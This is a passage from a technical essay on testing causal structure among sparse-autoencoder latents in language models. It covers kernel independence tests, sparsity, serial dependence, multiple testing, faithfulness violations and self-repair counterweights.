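Other ways of selecting data cause the same problem but are harder to notice. Suppose X and Y each fire independently on 1% of tokens, and the researcher keeps only the tokens on which at least one fires. Each feature then fires on about half of the kept tokens, so independence would predict that both fire on about 25% of them, but both fire on only 0.5%. Keeping only prompts that the model answers correctly is also risky, because if Z affects the answer, this conditions on a descendant of Z and opens the same path between X and Y.

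Selecting tokens on X alone does not cause this problem, because if Y is independent of X, it stays independent among tokens chosen by their X values. It is safest to draw tokens at random before looking at any feature. A researcher who needs more active tokens can keep every token on which Z fires and a random 1% of the others, then give each token in that 1% a weight of 100. This restores the original proportions, but an ordinary permutation test weights all rows equally, so it would need adapting.

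### Kernel widths when most values are zero

A random sample of latent values is mostly zeros. In *Llama Scope*, about 50 of 32,768 latents are active on a typical token, so the average latent fires on 0.15% of tokens. He, Shu and colleagues aimed to have fewer than 2% of latents fire on more than 10% of tokens.

The usual rule for the kernel's width fails on such data. *Kernel-based Tests for Joint Independence* (2016) states the rule as setting 2σ² to the median squared distance between pairs of observations. If a feature fires on a share $p$ of tokens, both members of a random pair are silent with probability $(1-p)^2$, and their distance is then zero. This probability exceeds one half whenever

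$$p < 1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt 2} \approx 0.29$$

The median distance is therefore zero for any feature that fires on fewer than about 29% of tokens, so the Gaussian kernel divides by zero. Nearly every SAE latent fires less often than this.

As σ shrinks towards zero, the Gaussian kernel stays at 1 for identical values and approaches 0 for all others. Two tokens where a feature is inactive then count as alike, but two where it is active count as different unless their activations match exactly. Apart from comparisons of a token with itself, HSIC then measures only whether the features fire together, not how strongly. A very large σ reduces HSIC to a multiple of the squared covariance.

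A fixed width between these extremes uses both kinds of information. Rubenstein and colleagues set σ to 1 for every variable in their simulations. For a sparse latent, the median distance among active tokens is a natural choice. It is computed from one feature at a time, so shuffling does not change it and the permutation test stays valid. Choosing the width to maximize the measured dependence between features requires separate data, and Choi and Kim (2024), in *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features*, note that splitting the data often reduces power.

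*Large sample analysis of the median heuristic* (Garreau, Jitkrittum and Kanagawa, 2017) notes that the median rule is widely used although few results explain why it works. The rule can also fail on data that are not sparse. *Optimal Kernel Choice for Score Function-based Causal Discovery* (2024) gives an example with 500 samples in which it leads to the wrong causal relationships.

Statisticians who study gene expression in single cells face the same excess of zeros, and they usually treat the zeros separately. *Spearman's rho for zero-inflated count data* (2025) does this for rank correlation, which is heavily distorted by ties at zero. *Directed Graphical Models and Causal Discovery for Zero-Inflated Data* (Yu, Drton and Shojaie, 2020) uses "hurdle" models, which describe separately whether a variable is zero and how large it is otherwise. Each parent enters the model twice, as a value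 and as an indicator of whether it is non-zero. Under a weak assumption, the exact causal graph can be identified from such data, whereas Gaussian data generally identify only a class of graphs. *ZIO* (2026) uses zero-inflated Poisson models and allows the graph to differ between datasets that share a causal order. Both methods assume a particular family of distributions, an assumption that kernel tests are meant to avoid.

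The same separation is possible within a kernel. Let $a$ be 1 if $x > 0$ and 0 otherwise, and define

$$k(x, x') = \mathbf{1}[a = a'] + a\,a' \exp\left(-\frac{(x - x')^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The first term compares whether the feature fires on each of two tokens, and the second compares how strongly it fires if it is active on both. The researcher has to decide how much weight to give each term. For a feature that fires on 1% of tokens, the second term is non-zero for only one pair of tokens in 10,000, so most of the evidence will come from whether the feature fires.

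### How many tokens a rare conjunction needs

Suppose X and Y fire independently, each on a share $q$ of tokens, and Z = XY, so that Z fires only when both do. The third central moment, which the Lancaster statistic squares when its kernels are plain products, is

$$\mathbb{E}[(X-q)(Y-q)(Z-q^2)] = q^2(1-q)^2$$

because only tokens on which both parents fire contribute to $\mathbb{E}[(X-q)(Y-q)Z]$, and the remaining term averages to zero. The moment is 1/16 when $q$ is one half, but 0.000098 when $q$ is 0.01.

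The interaction can be easy to detect even when the moment is small. At $q = 0.01$, if Z fires on exactly three tokens, all of them joint firings, a shuffled X would fire on the same three tokens about once in a million shuffles. Checking that X and Y are independent is harder. For the same $q$, independence predicts an average of one joint firing in 10,000 tokens. A sample of that size would contain none 37% of the time, so it cannot distinguish independent features from features that never fire together. A million tokens would give a hundred joint firings on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The check would then usually detect a joint-firing rate 28% above or below the prediction.

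A Gram matrix for a million tokens has 10¹² entries and takes 8 terabytes in double precision. At the average firing rate in *Llama Scope*, observing a hundred joint firings would take about 43 million tokens.

When silent latents are exactly zero, much of this matrix is redundant. In the example with $q = 0.01$, all three features are silent on 98% of tokens, so those rows are identical. The researcher can replace them with one row that carries their combined weight. This leaves about 20,000 rows, or 4 × 10⁸ entries, and gives exactly the same statistic. Shuffling one variable barely changes the number of distinct rows. The shortcut does not work for neurons, which are rarely exactly zero. It also works less well for latents recorded before a TopK step, though researchers may prefer to record them there because TopK makes latents dependent.

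Random Fourier features avoid the Gram matrix. A Gaussian kernel equals the average of $\cos(\omega(x-x'))$ over frequencies ω drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/σ. The researcher can sample R frequencies, replace each activation x with the 2R numbers $\cos(\omega_r x)$ and $\sin(\omega_r x)$, and compute covariances between these numbers. Zhang, Filippi and colleagues (2016), in *Large-Scale Kernel Methods for Independence Testing*, built HSIC tests this way and also estimated the threshold without permutations, in time proportional to the number of observations. On synthetic data, their approximations performed about as well as existing methods while using much less time and memory.

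With 50 frequencies, each variable has 100 features, which take 800 megabytes to store for a million tokens. The approximation helps less with the three-variable statistic, which combines every feature of X with every feature of Y and of Z. This requires 100³ products per token, or 10¹² in total, as many as the Gram matrix has entries. Using 10 frequencies lowers the total to 8 × 10⁹ but makes the approximation coarser.

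Using too few frequencies can hide a dependence at any sample size. Choi and Kim studied tests of whether two samples come from the same distribution. They proved that, for any fixed number of frequencies, there are infinitely many pairs of different distributions that the test detects barely more often than its false positive rate, however large the samples. This result is relevant to HSIC because HSIC compares a joint distribution with the one that independence would give. If the number of frequencies grows with the sample size, the test can match the full kernel test in less than quadratic time, but their guarantee requires smooth densities, which a latent with a spike at zero does not have.

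Stratified sampling reduces the number of rows instead. The researcher takes 100 tokens from each of the four combinations of X and Y firing or not firing. These 400 rows give a Gram matrix with 160,000 entries. Because the selection depends only on X and Y, it leaves the distribution of Z given X and Y unchanged. The third central moment for the conjunction rises to 1/16. The model still has to process about a million tokens to find 100 on which both features fire.

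This sample cannot show that X and Y are independent, because the researcher has made their firing independent by design. That check has to use the original random sample, where counting joint firings takes little compute. If the researcher skips it and a common cause drives X, Y and Z, the triple can be mistaken for a collider, because the balanced sample hides the dependence between X and Y that would have revealed the problem.

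### Tokens from the same document

Shuffling rows for a test is valid only if the rows are independent draws, and tokens from the same document are not independent. He, Shu and colleagues note that activations at different positions in a document tend to be highly correlated, and they shuffle activations from many documents when training their SAEs. This mixing helps training, but it doesn't make the test valid, because the sample still contains the same dependent tokens in a different order.

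As an extreme case, suppose X marks a document's language and Y its genre, both constant within each document. Ten documents of 1,000 tokens each give ten independent observations, not 10,000. Even if language and genre are unrelated, their correlation across ten documents typically differs from zero by about 0.3. A permutation test on 10,000 rows treats any correlation above 0.02 as significant, so it will usually reject independence.

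Rubenstein and colleagues replace shuffling with a *wild bootstrap*, which *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests* (2014) had already applied to HSIC. Let A be the matrix that the test sums, so that the statistic is $T = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}$. The method leaves the data in order and multiplies A by random weights:

$$T^* = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i,j} W_i A_{ij} W_j, \qquad W_t = e^{-1/\ell}\,W_{t-1} + \sqrt{1 - e^{-2/\ell}}\;\epsilon_t$$

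where the $\epsilon_t$ are independent standard normal draws. Each weight averages zero, and two weights $m$ steps apart have correlation $e^{-m/\ell}$. Neighbouring tokens get similar weights, so $T^*$ keeps the extra variability that comes from their resemblance. Distant tokens get unrelated weights, which cancel out any systematic interaction. The researcher draws a few hundred sets of weights and rejects if T exceeds 95% of the resulting values.

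The Lancaster test requires this once for each of the three ways the distribution might factorise. To test whether Z is independent of the pair (X, Y), the researcher multiplies the centred matrices for X and Y, centres the product again, and multiplies the result by the centred matrix for Z. The extra centring does not change T, but it gives $T^*$ the right distribution.

The guarantee holds for large samples under four conditions. The kernels must be bounded and not change too abruptly, which the Gaussian kernel satisfies. The process must be stationary, meaning its statistical behaviour does not change over time. The dependence between the past and everything at least $m$ steps later must shrink faster than $m^{-6}$. Finally, $\ell$ must grow with the sample size, but more slowly.

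To test the method, Rubenstein and colleagues generated three unrelated series of 1,000 observations, 200 times for each strength of serial dependence. As the dependence grew, the permutation test's false positive rate rose far above the nominal 5%, while the wild bootstrap controlled it. They also shifted one of the three series in their exchange-rate data by 800 steps, which broke its link with the others. The Lancaster test no longer rejected, with p-values between 0.20 and 0.27. A similar control for a network is to take Z from a different document than X and Y, and if the test still rejects regularly, it is miscalibrated.

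Choosing $\ell$ is the hard part. *Kernel-based independence and mean independence tests for weakly dependent data* (Diz-Castro, Febrero-Bande and González-Manteiga, 2026) reports results for HSIC with a related wild bootstrap on unrelated series of 1,000 random curves. The table gives the false positive rates at a nominal 5% level. The range is the number of steps over which the bootstrap weights are correlated.

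| Range of the weights | No serial dependence | Strong serial dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent weights) | 5.2% | 91.9% |
| 8 | 4.8% | 24.4% |
| 20 | 3.5% | 10.2% |
| 40 | 1.9% | 5.8% |

A short range leaves many false positives when dependence is strong, and a long one makes the test reject too rarely when dependence is weak. Diz-Castro and colleagues describe choosing the range automatically as an open problem.

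Text is a difficult case because a topic can persist for a whole document. Rubenstein and colleagues used $\ell = 20$, which would be far too short for a topic that lasts 1,000 tokens. If documents are independent and have a maximum length, dependence disappears beyond that length, as the theory requires. But $\ell$ then has to be comparable to a document's length, and the sample has to contain many documents. Stationarity is also doubtful, since the first tokens of a document have much less context than later ones.

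Another option is to shuffle whole documents, pairing the X values from one with the Y values from another. *Independence Testing for Temporal Data* (2019) uses a similar method that permutes blocks of observations. Such methods assume more than independence at each token, and Diz-Castro and colleagues point out that related schemes need the entire X series to be independent of the entire Y series. If X depends on Y at the previous token but not at the current one, a researcher testing for dependence at the current token may get a false positive.

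Taking one random token from each document avoids these problems. If the documents are independent draws, with duplicates removed, the rows are independent too and ordinary permutation is valid. This takes more computation, because with documents of 1,024 tokens the model has to process about 500 tokens on average to reach the one recorded. For triples whose positions have a fixed role in a prompt, such as the year a war began, each prompt supplies only one row anyway, so no extra computation is needed. In either case, choosing the position where Z is most active would bring back the selection problem.

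One can also take several widely spaced tokens from each document. *Testing for Serial Independence via Auto Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion* (2026) gives a test of whether a series depends on its own past at a chosen lag, which could help choose the spacing. Here too, a non-rejection is weak evidence of independence.

### Two trillion triples

If any two latents in one layer could be the parents of any latent in the next, two layers of 16,000 latents each give about 2 × 10¹² triples. A test with a 5% false positive rate could report up to 100 billion colliders where none exist.

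A Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 / (2 × 10¹²), or 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴. Permutation tests cannot reach this threshold in practice. The original arrangement counts as one of the B + 1 arrangements used to compute a valid p-value, so the p-value is never below 1/(B + 1). With 500 shuffles the minimum is about 0.002, and reaching the Bonferroni threshold would take about 4 × 10¹³ shuffles for each hypothesis. A search over two layers must therefore shortlist hypotheses before running any kernel tests.

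Screening features by their correlation with Z would discard both parents of an exclusive-or. The virtual weights between latents are a better starting point. They do not depend on the sample, so using them cannot bias a later test, but few are close enough to zero to rule out a parent. Attribution also uses the activations. It estimates from an output's gradient how much the output would change under a specified intervention, such as setting a latent to zero.

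*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that observational scores, including correlations and linear-probe coefficients, do not in general determine the effect of an intervention, because natural inputs may never vary in the direction that the intervention changes. When Gemma-2-9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak", removing the latent that an observational method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, gradients predicted the direction of non-zero ablation effects on the answer's probability in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for linear probes.

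The same calculation works with a later feature Z as the output. One backward pass per input estimates the effect of every earlier latent on Z. The gradient is zero wherever Z is inactive, so the researcher should use Z's value before its activation function.

Ranking latents by their average effect can still miss joint causes. In the conjunction with $q = 0.01$, silencing X changes Z on only one token in 10,000. In the exclusive-or, the gradient times the value of X is positive as often as it is negative, so its average is zero. Ranking latents by their average absolute effect, or by their largest effects, is less likely to miss such parents.

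The false discovery rate is the expected share of reported findings that are false. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls it at level $\alpha$ by finding the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest of the $m$ p-values is at most $k\alpha/m$. It then reports the findings with the $k$ smallest p-values. For a triple, the p-value can be the largest of the three p-values from the Lancaster test.

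A shortlist of 50 candidate parents has 1,225 pairs, so Bonferroni at 5% requires p-values below about 0.00004, which takes at least 24,500 shuffles. If the procedure reports 20 pairs at a false discovery rate of 10%, the threshold is 0.0016, which takes about 610 shuffles. The procedure guarantees this rate only if the tests are independent or positively dependent in a certain sense, and tests of pairs that share a latent may be neither. Benjamini and Yekutieli's stricter version allows any dependence but divides the threshold by about 7.7 in this example.

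Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used a different method, knockoffs, to find latents related to the sentiment of film reviews. The method creates an artificial copy of each latent that preserves the correlations among latents but carries no extra information about the sentiment label. A latent counts as a discovery only if it predicts the label sufficiently better than its copy. Enkhbayar kept the 512 most active of Pythia-70M's 32,768 latents and selected 129 of them at a false discovery rate of 10%, using 4,096 sentences.

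The guarantee depends on generating the copies from the right distribution. Enkhbayar used a Gaussian approximation, which poorly fits latents that are mostly zero. Keeping only the most active latents can also discard rare but important ones. The method needs more samples than variables, and the 512 latents form 130,816 pairs, so extending it to joint causes would take far more data.

None of these corrections controls false claims that X and Y are independent, and their number grows with the list. A researcher who has set a tolerable level of dependence can control them by testing the hypothesis that the true level is at least that high. Rejecting this hypothesis is positive evidence that X and Y are nearly independent. The p-value for the whole V-structure claim is then the largest of this test's p-value and the three from the Lancaster test.

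The researcher should choose the shortlist, kernel widths and conditioning set on one group of documents and run the final tests on another. Splitting by token instead would put related tokens in both groups. Guo and colleagues similarly used 7,063 prompts for selection and 1,755 for evaluation. On the held-out prompts, ablating sets of latents selected by attribution had larger average effects than ablating sets selected by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients. Testing only the shortlist also allows a less strict significance threshold. With 20 candidates, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0025, which a test with 399 shuffles can reach.

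The researcher also has to fix the size of the confirmation sample in advance, because adding documents until a p-value falls below the threshold produces extra false positives. For claims that researchers check by intervention, *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) offers confidence sequences, which remain valid however often the evaluator looks at the results.

Errors can enter at every step, so it helps to run the full procedure on artificial data with known causes. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generates sparse features whose firing rates follow a power law by default, as concept frequencies do in natural data. A researcher could add a downstream feature with two known parents to some datasets but not to others, then count how many true colliders the procedure finds and how many it reports falsely.

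## What a negative result means: faithfulness in trained networks

Suppose a test finds no dependence between X and Z in 50,000 inputs. A researcher who concludes that X has no effect on Z is assuming faithfulness, because the causal Markov condition does not support that conclusion.

A negative result can also come from a small sample or from a test that cannot detect the dependence, as happens with the Lancaster test on some colliders. More data or a different test can solve those problems. But if X affects Z and the two are still exactly independent, faithfulness fails, and no test of that pair alone can find the edge.

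### The measure-zero argument

The usual defence of faithfulness is that violations have probability zero. Take a linear model in which X affects Z both directly and through an intermediate feature M:

$$M = aX + \varepsilon_M, \qquad Z = cX + bM + \varepsilon_Z$$

If X has variance 1, its covariance with Z is $c + ab$. X and Z are uncorrelated only when $c = -ab$, which defines a surface of zero volume in the three-dimensional space of weights.

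In *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks*, which first appeared in 1995, Meek (2013) proves that the parameters giving an unfaithful model have volume zero for every acyclic graph with discrete variables. The paper also gives a new proof of the same result for linear Gaussian models, where it was already known. Any independence that the graph does not imply holds only where some polynomial in the parameters equals zero. Meek shows that this polynomial is never zero everywhere, so its solutions have volume zero. A graph has finitely many such independences, so all their solutions together also have volume zero. Parameters drawn from a distribution with a density therefore have probability zero of giving an unfaithful model.

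*Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (Boeken, Forré and Mooij, 2024) drops the restriction to linear and discrete models and proves that, for any graph, the faithful models are "open and dense" among all models with that graph. This means that a small enough change to a faithful model leaves it faithful, and an arbitrarily small change can make an unfaithful model faithful. Unfaithful models are therefore rare in a different sense from having zero volume. Boeken and colleagues point out that a nowhere dense subset of an interval can still take up half its length.

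Boeken and colleagues also warn that the result does not automatically hold within a restricted class of models, such as trained networks. In the general theorem, a "small change" can mean replacing a variable's value with a random one on a tiny share of runs. That would make a network faithful, but real forward passes have no such randomness. They also prove that faithfulness is still typical in the restricted class of models with smooth, bounded densities. This proof doesn't cover trained networks, because an activation takes a single value once its parents are fixed and so has no such density.

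### Violations that fill a region of weight space

Meek's polynomials come from linear and discrete models, and many networks use a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. Suppose X and Y lie between 0 and 1 on all the data, and

$$Z = \max(0,\; w_1X + w_2Y + \beta)$$

Z never fires on the data if $\beta$ is at or below $-(\max(w_1,0) + \max(w_2,0))$. When $w_1$, $w_2$ and $\beta$ are each uniform between −1 and 1, this happens for 13/48 of the possible values, about 27%. X and Y are still parents of Z in Geiger and colleagues' sense, because some values outside the observed range would make Z fire. But Z is constant on the data, so it is independent of every other variable. Here the faithfulness violations have positive volume in parameter space, and a small change to the weights usually leaves Z inactive. Boeken and colleagues give a constant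 variable as one of their basic examples of unfaithfulness.

A constant Z is easy to notice because its variance is zero, but a parent that has no effect on Z in the data is harder to notice. Let Z = max(X, Y), which a network can build from ReLUs as X + max(0, Y − X), and suppose X ranges from 2 to 3 on the data while Y ranges from 0 to 1. Then Z equals X on every input. Z still varies, but no test will find a dependence on Y beyond what Y shares with X. The negative result correctly describes how the network behaves on these inputs, but the edge from Y to Z exists, and other text might reveal it.

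The measure-zero argument also assumes that the weights come from a smooth distribution. *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, discussed below, states this condition explicitly. Random initialisation satisfies it, but training then moves the weights towards values that reduce the loss. This probably does not produce exact cancellations in smooth networks. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that gradient descent does not move the weights into one particular set of volume zero, and the same reasoning should apply to surfaces such as $c = -ab$. But training can bring the weights very close to such a surface. If making Z insensitive to X reduces the loss, training might leave $c + ab$ at 0.001, which satisfies faithfulness but takes millions of inputs to detect. Quantisation rounds weights to a coarse grid, which gives exact cancellation a positive probability.

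### Near-violations in finite samples

Meek suggested that the interesting problems in learning from data involve near violations of faithfulness. For any sample size, some faithful models contain dependences too weak to detect. Zhang and Spirtes therefore proposed a stronger assumption in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2012). In a linear Gaussian model, λ-strong-faithfulness requires the correlation between two variables, given any set of others, to exceed λ in absolute value whenever that set does not separate them in the graph. For any positive λ, we can then choose a sample size in advance that keeps the error rate low for every model that satisfies the assumption, which plain faithfulness does not guarantee.

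The drawback of this protection is that violations of the stronger assumption are not rare. In *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013) measured how much of the weight space these violations occupy in linear Gaussian models. Each unfaithful surface becomes a slab whose thickness grows with λ, and larger graphs have more surfaces, which are also more curved. They drew weights uniformly between −1 and 1 for 10,000 random graphs at each setting. The third column of the table gives their results for ten variables with about two neighbours each.

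The last column comes from a lower bound they prove for a graph in which one variable feeds several others, all of which feed a final one. With $p$ variables, the share of weight values that violate λ-strong-faithfulness is at least

$$1 - (1-\lambda)^{(p-2)(2^{p-3}+1)}$$

The column uses $p = 10$, so the first variable feeds eight intermediate ones. This resembles a network in which one feature affects a later feature through eight units in the layer between them.

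| λ | Inputs needed to detect a correlation of λ four times out of five | Violations in sparse random graphs | Lower bound with eight parallel paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 800 | nearly all | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 78,000 | about 90% | over 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 7.8 million | about 70% | 64% |

Strong individual effects do little to reduce the problem when many parallel paths join two variables, as they do in neural networks, because strong effects can cancel each other as well as weak ones can. Uhler and colleagues tested this by excluding weights below 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 in absolute value. The exclusion helped a great deal in trees, where only one path joins any two variables, and less in graphs with a single loop (ignoring edge direction). It made hardly any difference in graphs with many parallel paths.

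These shares overstate the risk for a single triple, because a graph counts as a violation if any one of its many conditional correlations is too small, while a V-structure test uses only a few of them. Knowing the order of the variables also reduces the risk. In the linear example, if X comes before M and M before Z, the covariance of X and Z given M depends only on $c$, apart from a positive factor. A researcher can then test that one quantity, and Uhler and colleagues note that the question of strong faithfulness does not arise. The order is known in a network, but the method also requires conditioning on the other variables that come before Z. Conditioning on enough activations makes X constant, as the previous sections explained, while recording only a few features leaves out some intermediate ones.

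Olko, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) made similar measurements on nonlinear data in *Since Faithfulness Fails*. They generated the data from small neural networks with random weights and added Gaussian noise, then estimated the largest λ at which each dataset was strongly faithful. They measured dependence with partial Spearman correlation. With six variables and an average of one neighbour each, only about half of the distributions were strongly faithful at λ = 0.03, and 20% at λ = 0.1.

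They then tried to recover five-variable graphs from 90 datasets. For each variable and each possible set of parents, they fitted several separate networks of the same design as those that generated the data, and they scored every possible graph. This removes most sources of error apart from limited data. The method recovered the graph for 6 datasets using 80 samples from each, 26 using 250, 34 using 2,500 and 35 using 8,000. Even with 8,000 samples, it got almost a quarter of the edges wrong on average. The estimated λ was around 0.2 for datasets that needed only 20 samples and below 0.05 for all those that needed 8,000.

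Olko and colleagues also ran four published methods on 90 distributions over ten variables. The methods tended to make fewer errors when λ was larger (rank correlation −0.46). These results do not transfer directly to features inside a trained network, because the weights were random and every variable had its own noise. Olko and colleagues also measured dependence by rank correlation, which can miss relations that rise and then fall, so a kernel test might detect some of the relations they counted as too weak.

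A researcher can allow for near-violations of faithfulness by reporting a negative result as an upper limit on the strength of the dependence. With 10,000 independent inputs and an observed correlation of zero, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.02 to 0.02. The data rule out a stronger linear dependence at that confidence level, but they do not show that the edge is absent.

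### Cancelling paths

Whether a cancellation violates faithfulness depends on which variables are in the graph. If $c = -ab$ in the linear model, substituting for M gives $Z = b\varepsilon_M + \varepsilon_Z$. X drops out, so overwriting X and letting M respond leaves Z unchanged. If the researcher has recorded only X and Z, the graph has no edge between them, and the negative result is correct. If M is also in the graph, X is a parent of Z, because overwriting X while holding M fixed does change Z. The independence of X and Z then violates faithfulness.

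In that second case, X and Z are independent but become dependent given M, and M depends on both, as in a collider X → M ← Z. Marx and colleagues cite a proof that no observational test can distinguish the two graphs. Layer order can rule out the collider, because the network computes M before Z. A direct edge from X to Z is then the natural explanation, but an unrecorded feature that affects both M and Z would produce the same pattern without that edge. Features in nearby layers usually share causes, so the pattern is a good reason to intervene but does not prove that the edge exists.

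Partial cancellation leaves faithfulness intact and only makes the dependence weaker. Let X have variance 1 and affect Z directly with weight 1, while a second path carries an opposing effect of size $g$. If the remaining noise in Z also has variance 1, the correlation between X and Z is

$$\frac{1-g}{\sqrt{(1-g)^2 + 1}}$$

When the second path cancels none of the effect, the correlation is 0.71, and a test needs about 13 inputs to detect it four times out of five. When the second path cancels half of the effect, the correlation falls to 0.45 and the test needs about 37 inputs. It needs about 790 inputs at 90% cancellation and about 78,000 at 99%. More data stops helping only when the cancellation is complete ($g = 1$), because the correlation is then zero.

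### Counterweights in language models

Language models contain opposing paths. When a researcher ablates a component, later components often change in ways that preserve part of the behaviour, which is called self-repair. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much of self-repair comes from opposition that existed before the ablation.

They studied four instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. Each model had to judge whether a statement was true or false, and each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model they identified a "core" of one or two neurons that carried much of the verdict. They then set the core's activation to a chosen dose δ:

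$$a(\delta) = m - \frac{\delta}{2}\,\Delta$$

Here $m$ is the average of the core's activations on the two statements, and Δ is its activation on the partner minus its activation on the original. At δ = 1 the core keeps its normal value, at 0 it carries no information about which statement the model received, and at −1 it takes the partner's value. Setting an activation to zero, or to its average over a dataset, also amounts to some dose, but the researcher doesn't choose that dose and it varies from pair to pair.

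With the core held at a given dose, they measured the contribution of each later direction $r$, such as a neuron or part of an attention head. They replaced its activation with the value it takes on the partner statement, where the core is held at the corresponding dose, and recorded how far the score for the correct answer fell relative to the incorrect one. Between δ = −1 and δ = 1, this contribution approximately followed a straight line, which they call the affine law:

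$$E_r(\delta) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\delta$$

The intercept $\mathrm{own}_r$ is the direction's contribution when the core is neutral. The slope $\gamma_r$ measures how much of the core's signal reaches the verdict through $r$. If the slope is positive, $r$ is a "relay", which passes the signal on. If it is negative, $r$ is a "counterweight", which opposes the signal. One Gemma counterweight lowered the correct answer's lead by 2.1 in the normal model and raised it by 3.9 once the core's signal was sufficiently reversed.

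Of the 81 directions that the core could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero: 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the significance threshold. The ratio of counterweights to relays does not describe the models as a whole, because Ahmad and colleagues had picked directions whose weights strongly promote or suppress words for truth and falsity.

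The counterweights are cancelling paths, but they cancel only part of the core's effect. Giving the core its partner's value, with all the counterweights free to respond, still removed 52.7–56.6% of the model's total effect on the verdict. In Llama, changing a single neuron reduced the total from 7.78 to 3.67. An observational test should easily detect a dependence that strong. The affine law also doesn't push the opposing slopes towards exact cancellation, since each slope is a fixed property of the trained network. The experiment covers only one task and one token position, so cancellation may be stronger elsewhere.

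Directions tended to have steeper slopes when their input weights aligned more closely with the core's output weights, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. A researcher with a surprising negative result could use this alignment to find possible counterweights between X and Z, add them to the recorded variables and repeat the test with them held fixed.

### Self-repair and control systems

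Earlier studies mostly described self-repair as a response to damage. As Ahmad and colleagues recount, researchers studying how GPT-2 Small identifies the indirect object of a sentence found "backup" attention heads that seemed to take over when the main ones were ablated. Others found that later layers in Chinchilla 7B compensated for ablated ones, and called this the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda, in what Ahmad and colleagues consider the most systematic study, concluded that self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism. They attributed part of it to the normalisation that rescales the residual stream.

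The two accounts have different consequences for faithfulness. Suppose a backup B fires exactly when the core C does not, and Z fires if either does. Z then fires on every input, so it is independent of C even though C is one of its parents. If B and C switch at thresholds well away from the data, this violation survives small changes to the weights. Ablating C alone would not reveal its role either, which is why researchers sometimes ablate components together. Under the affine law, by contrast, compensation is exact only if the slopes happen to have the right sum.

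Ahmad and colleagues' evidence favours the affine law on their task. A backup that switched on only after damage would add nothing new at first and then contribute more, but the contributions they measured changed steadily. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. These results do not rule out other smooth curves. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked. In the GPT-2 Small task, seven of the ten attention heads they could test followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

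There is a general argument that some systems cancel effects reliably. Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, considers control systems, such as a thermostat that keeps a room at a set temperature. In the simplest example, a disturbance D and the controller's output O add up to a controlled quantity P, and the controller keeps adjusting O until P reaches its target:

$$P = O + D, \qquad \frac{dO}{dt} = k(R - P)$$

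where R is the target and $k$ sets the speed of the adjustment. In a simulation with a constant target and a slowly varying disturbance, O and D had a correlation of −0.999, although D affects O only through P. Yet P had a correlation of just 0.043 with D and 0.002 with O, both indistinguishable from zero. Changing the parameters does not restore the missing correlations, and neither does collecting more data. The measure-zero argument has no force here, because removing the effect of D on P is what the controller is for.

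The argument depends on feedback. The controller measures P itself, so it corrects for every disturbance, including those it cannot detect separately. Kennaway contrasts this with a device that measures the disturbance and calculates an offset. Such a device would let through any disturbance it failed to measure and any error in its calculation. Within a single forward pass, a network can only use this second method, because no later activation can affect an earlier one. A counterweight that reads the core and writes an opposing signal therefore cancels the core's effect only as accurately as its weights allow.

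Two feedback loops outside the forward pass come closer to Kennaway's case. During training, the loss measures the network's output and gradient descent corrects the weights, which can push two opposing paths towards cancelling each other. During text generation, the model's output becomes part of its input, so the model could correct that output several tokens later. If it keeps correcting how formal the text is, a feature that tracks formality might stay nearly constant. A researcher can test for this by comparing generated text with human-written text.

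### Exclusive-or and modular addition

Cancelling paths violate faithfulness only when the weights are finely tuned, but an exclusive-or does so whenever its inputs are balanced, because each parent is then independent of the result, as in the matching bell example. Modular addition, a simple training task, has the same property for any modulus $p$. A network receives two numbers $a$ and $b$ between 0 and $p - 1$ and has to return the remainder of $a + b$ after division by $p$. Exclusive-or is the case $p = 2$.

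Suppose the training examples cover every pair equally often. If $a = 3$, the answer takes every possible value exactly once as $b$ runs through its $p$ values. Knowing $a$ alone therefore tells us nothing about the answer, and neither does knowing $b$ alone. An accurate network's answer must then be independent of each input taken alone, whatever mechanism the network uses.

Training pushes the network toward this violation. The network's answer is the number with the highest score, so small changes to the weights of a perfect network leave all its answers correct. The weights that solve the task therefore fill a region with positive volume, and every network in that region violates faithfulness. Meek's theorem does not apply because it treats the probabilities in the model as free parameters, whereas here the researcher chose uniform inputs and the task fixed the other probabilities.

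Internal features can behave in the same way. Let $p$ be at least 3, and suppose a network represents each number as an angle, with

$$X = \cos\frac{2\pi a}{p}, \qquad Y = \cos\frac{2\pi b}{p}, \qquad Z = \cos\frac{2\pi (a+b)}{p}$$

Z is independent of X and of Y separately, so a search that tests pairs of features would discard both. But Z equals XY minus the product of the two sines, so the average of XYZ is 1/4. It would be zero if the three features were mutually independent, so a Lancaster test can find the dependence.

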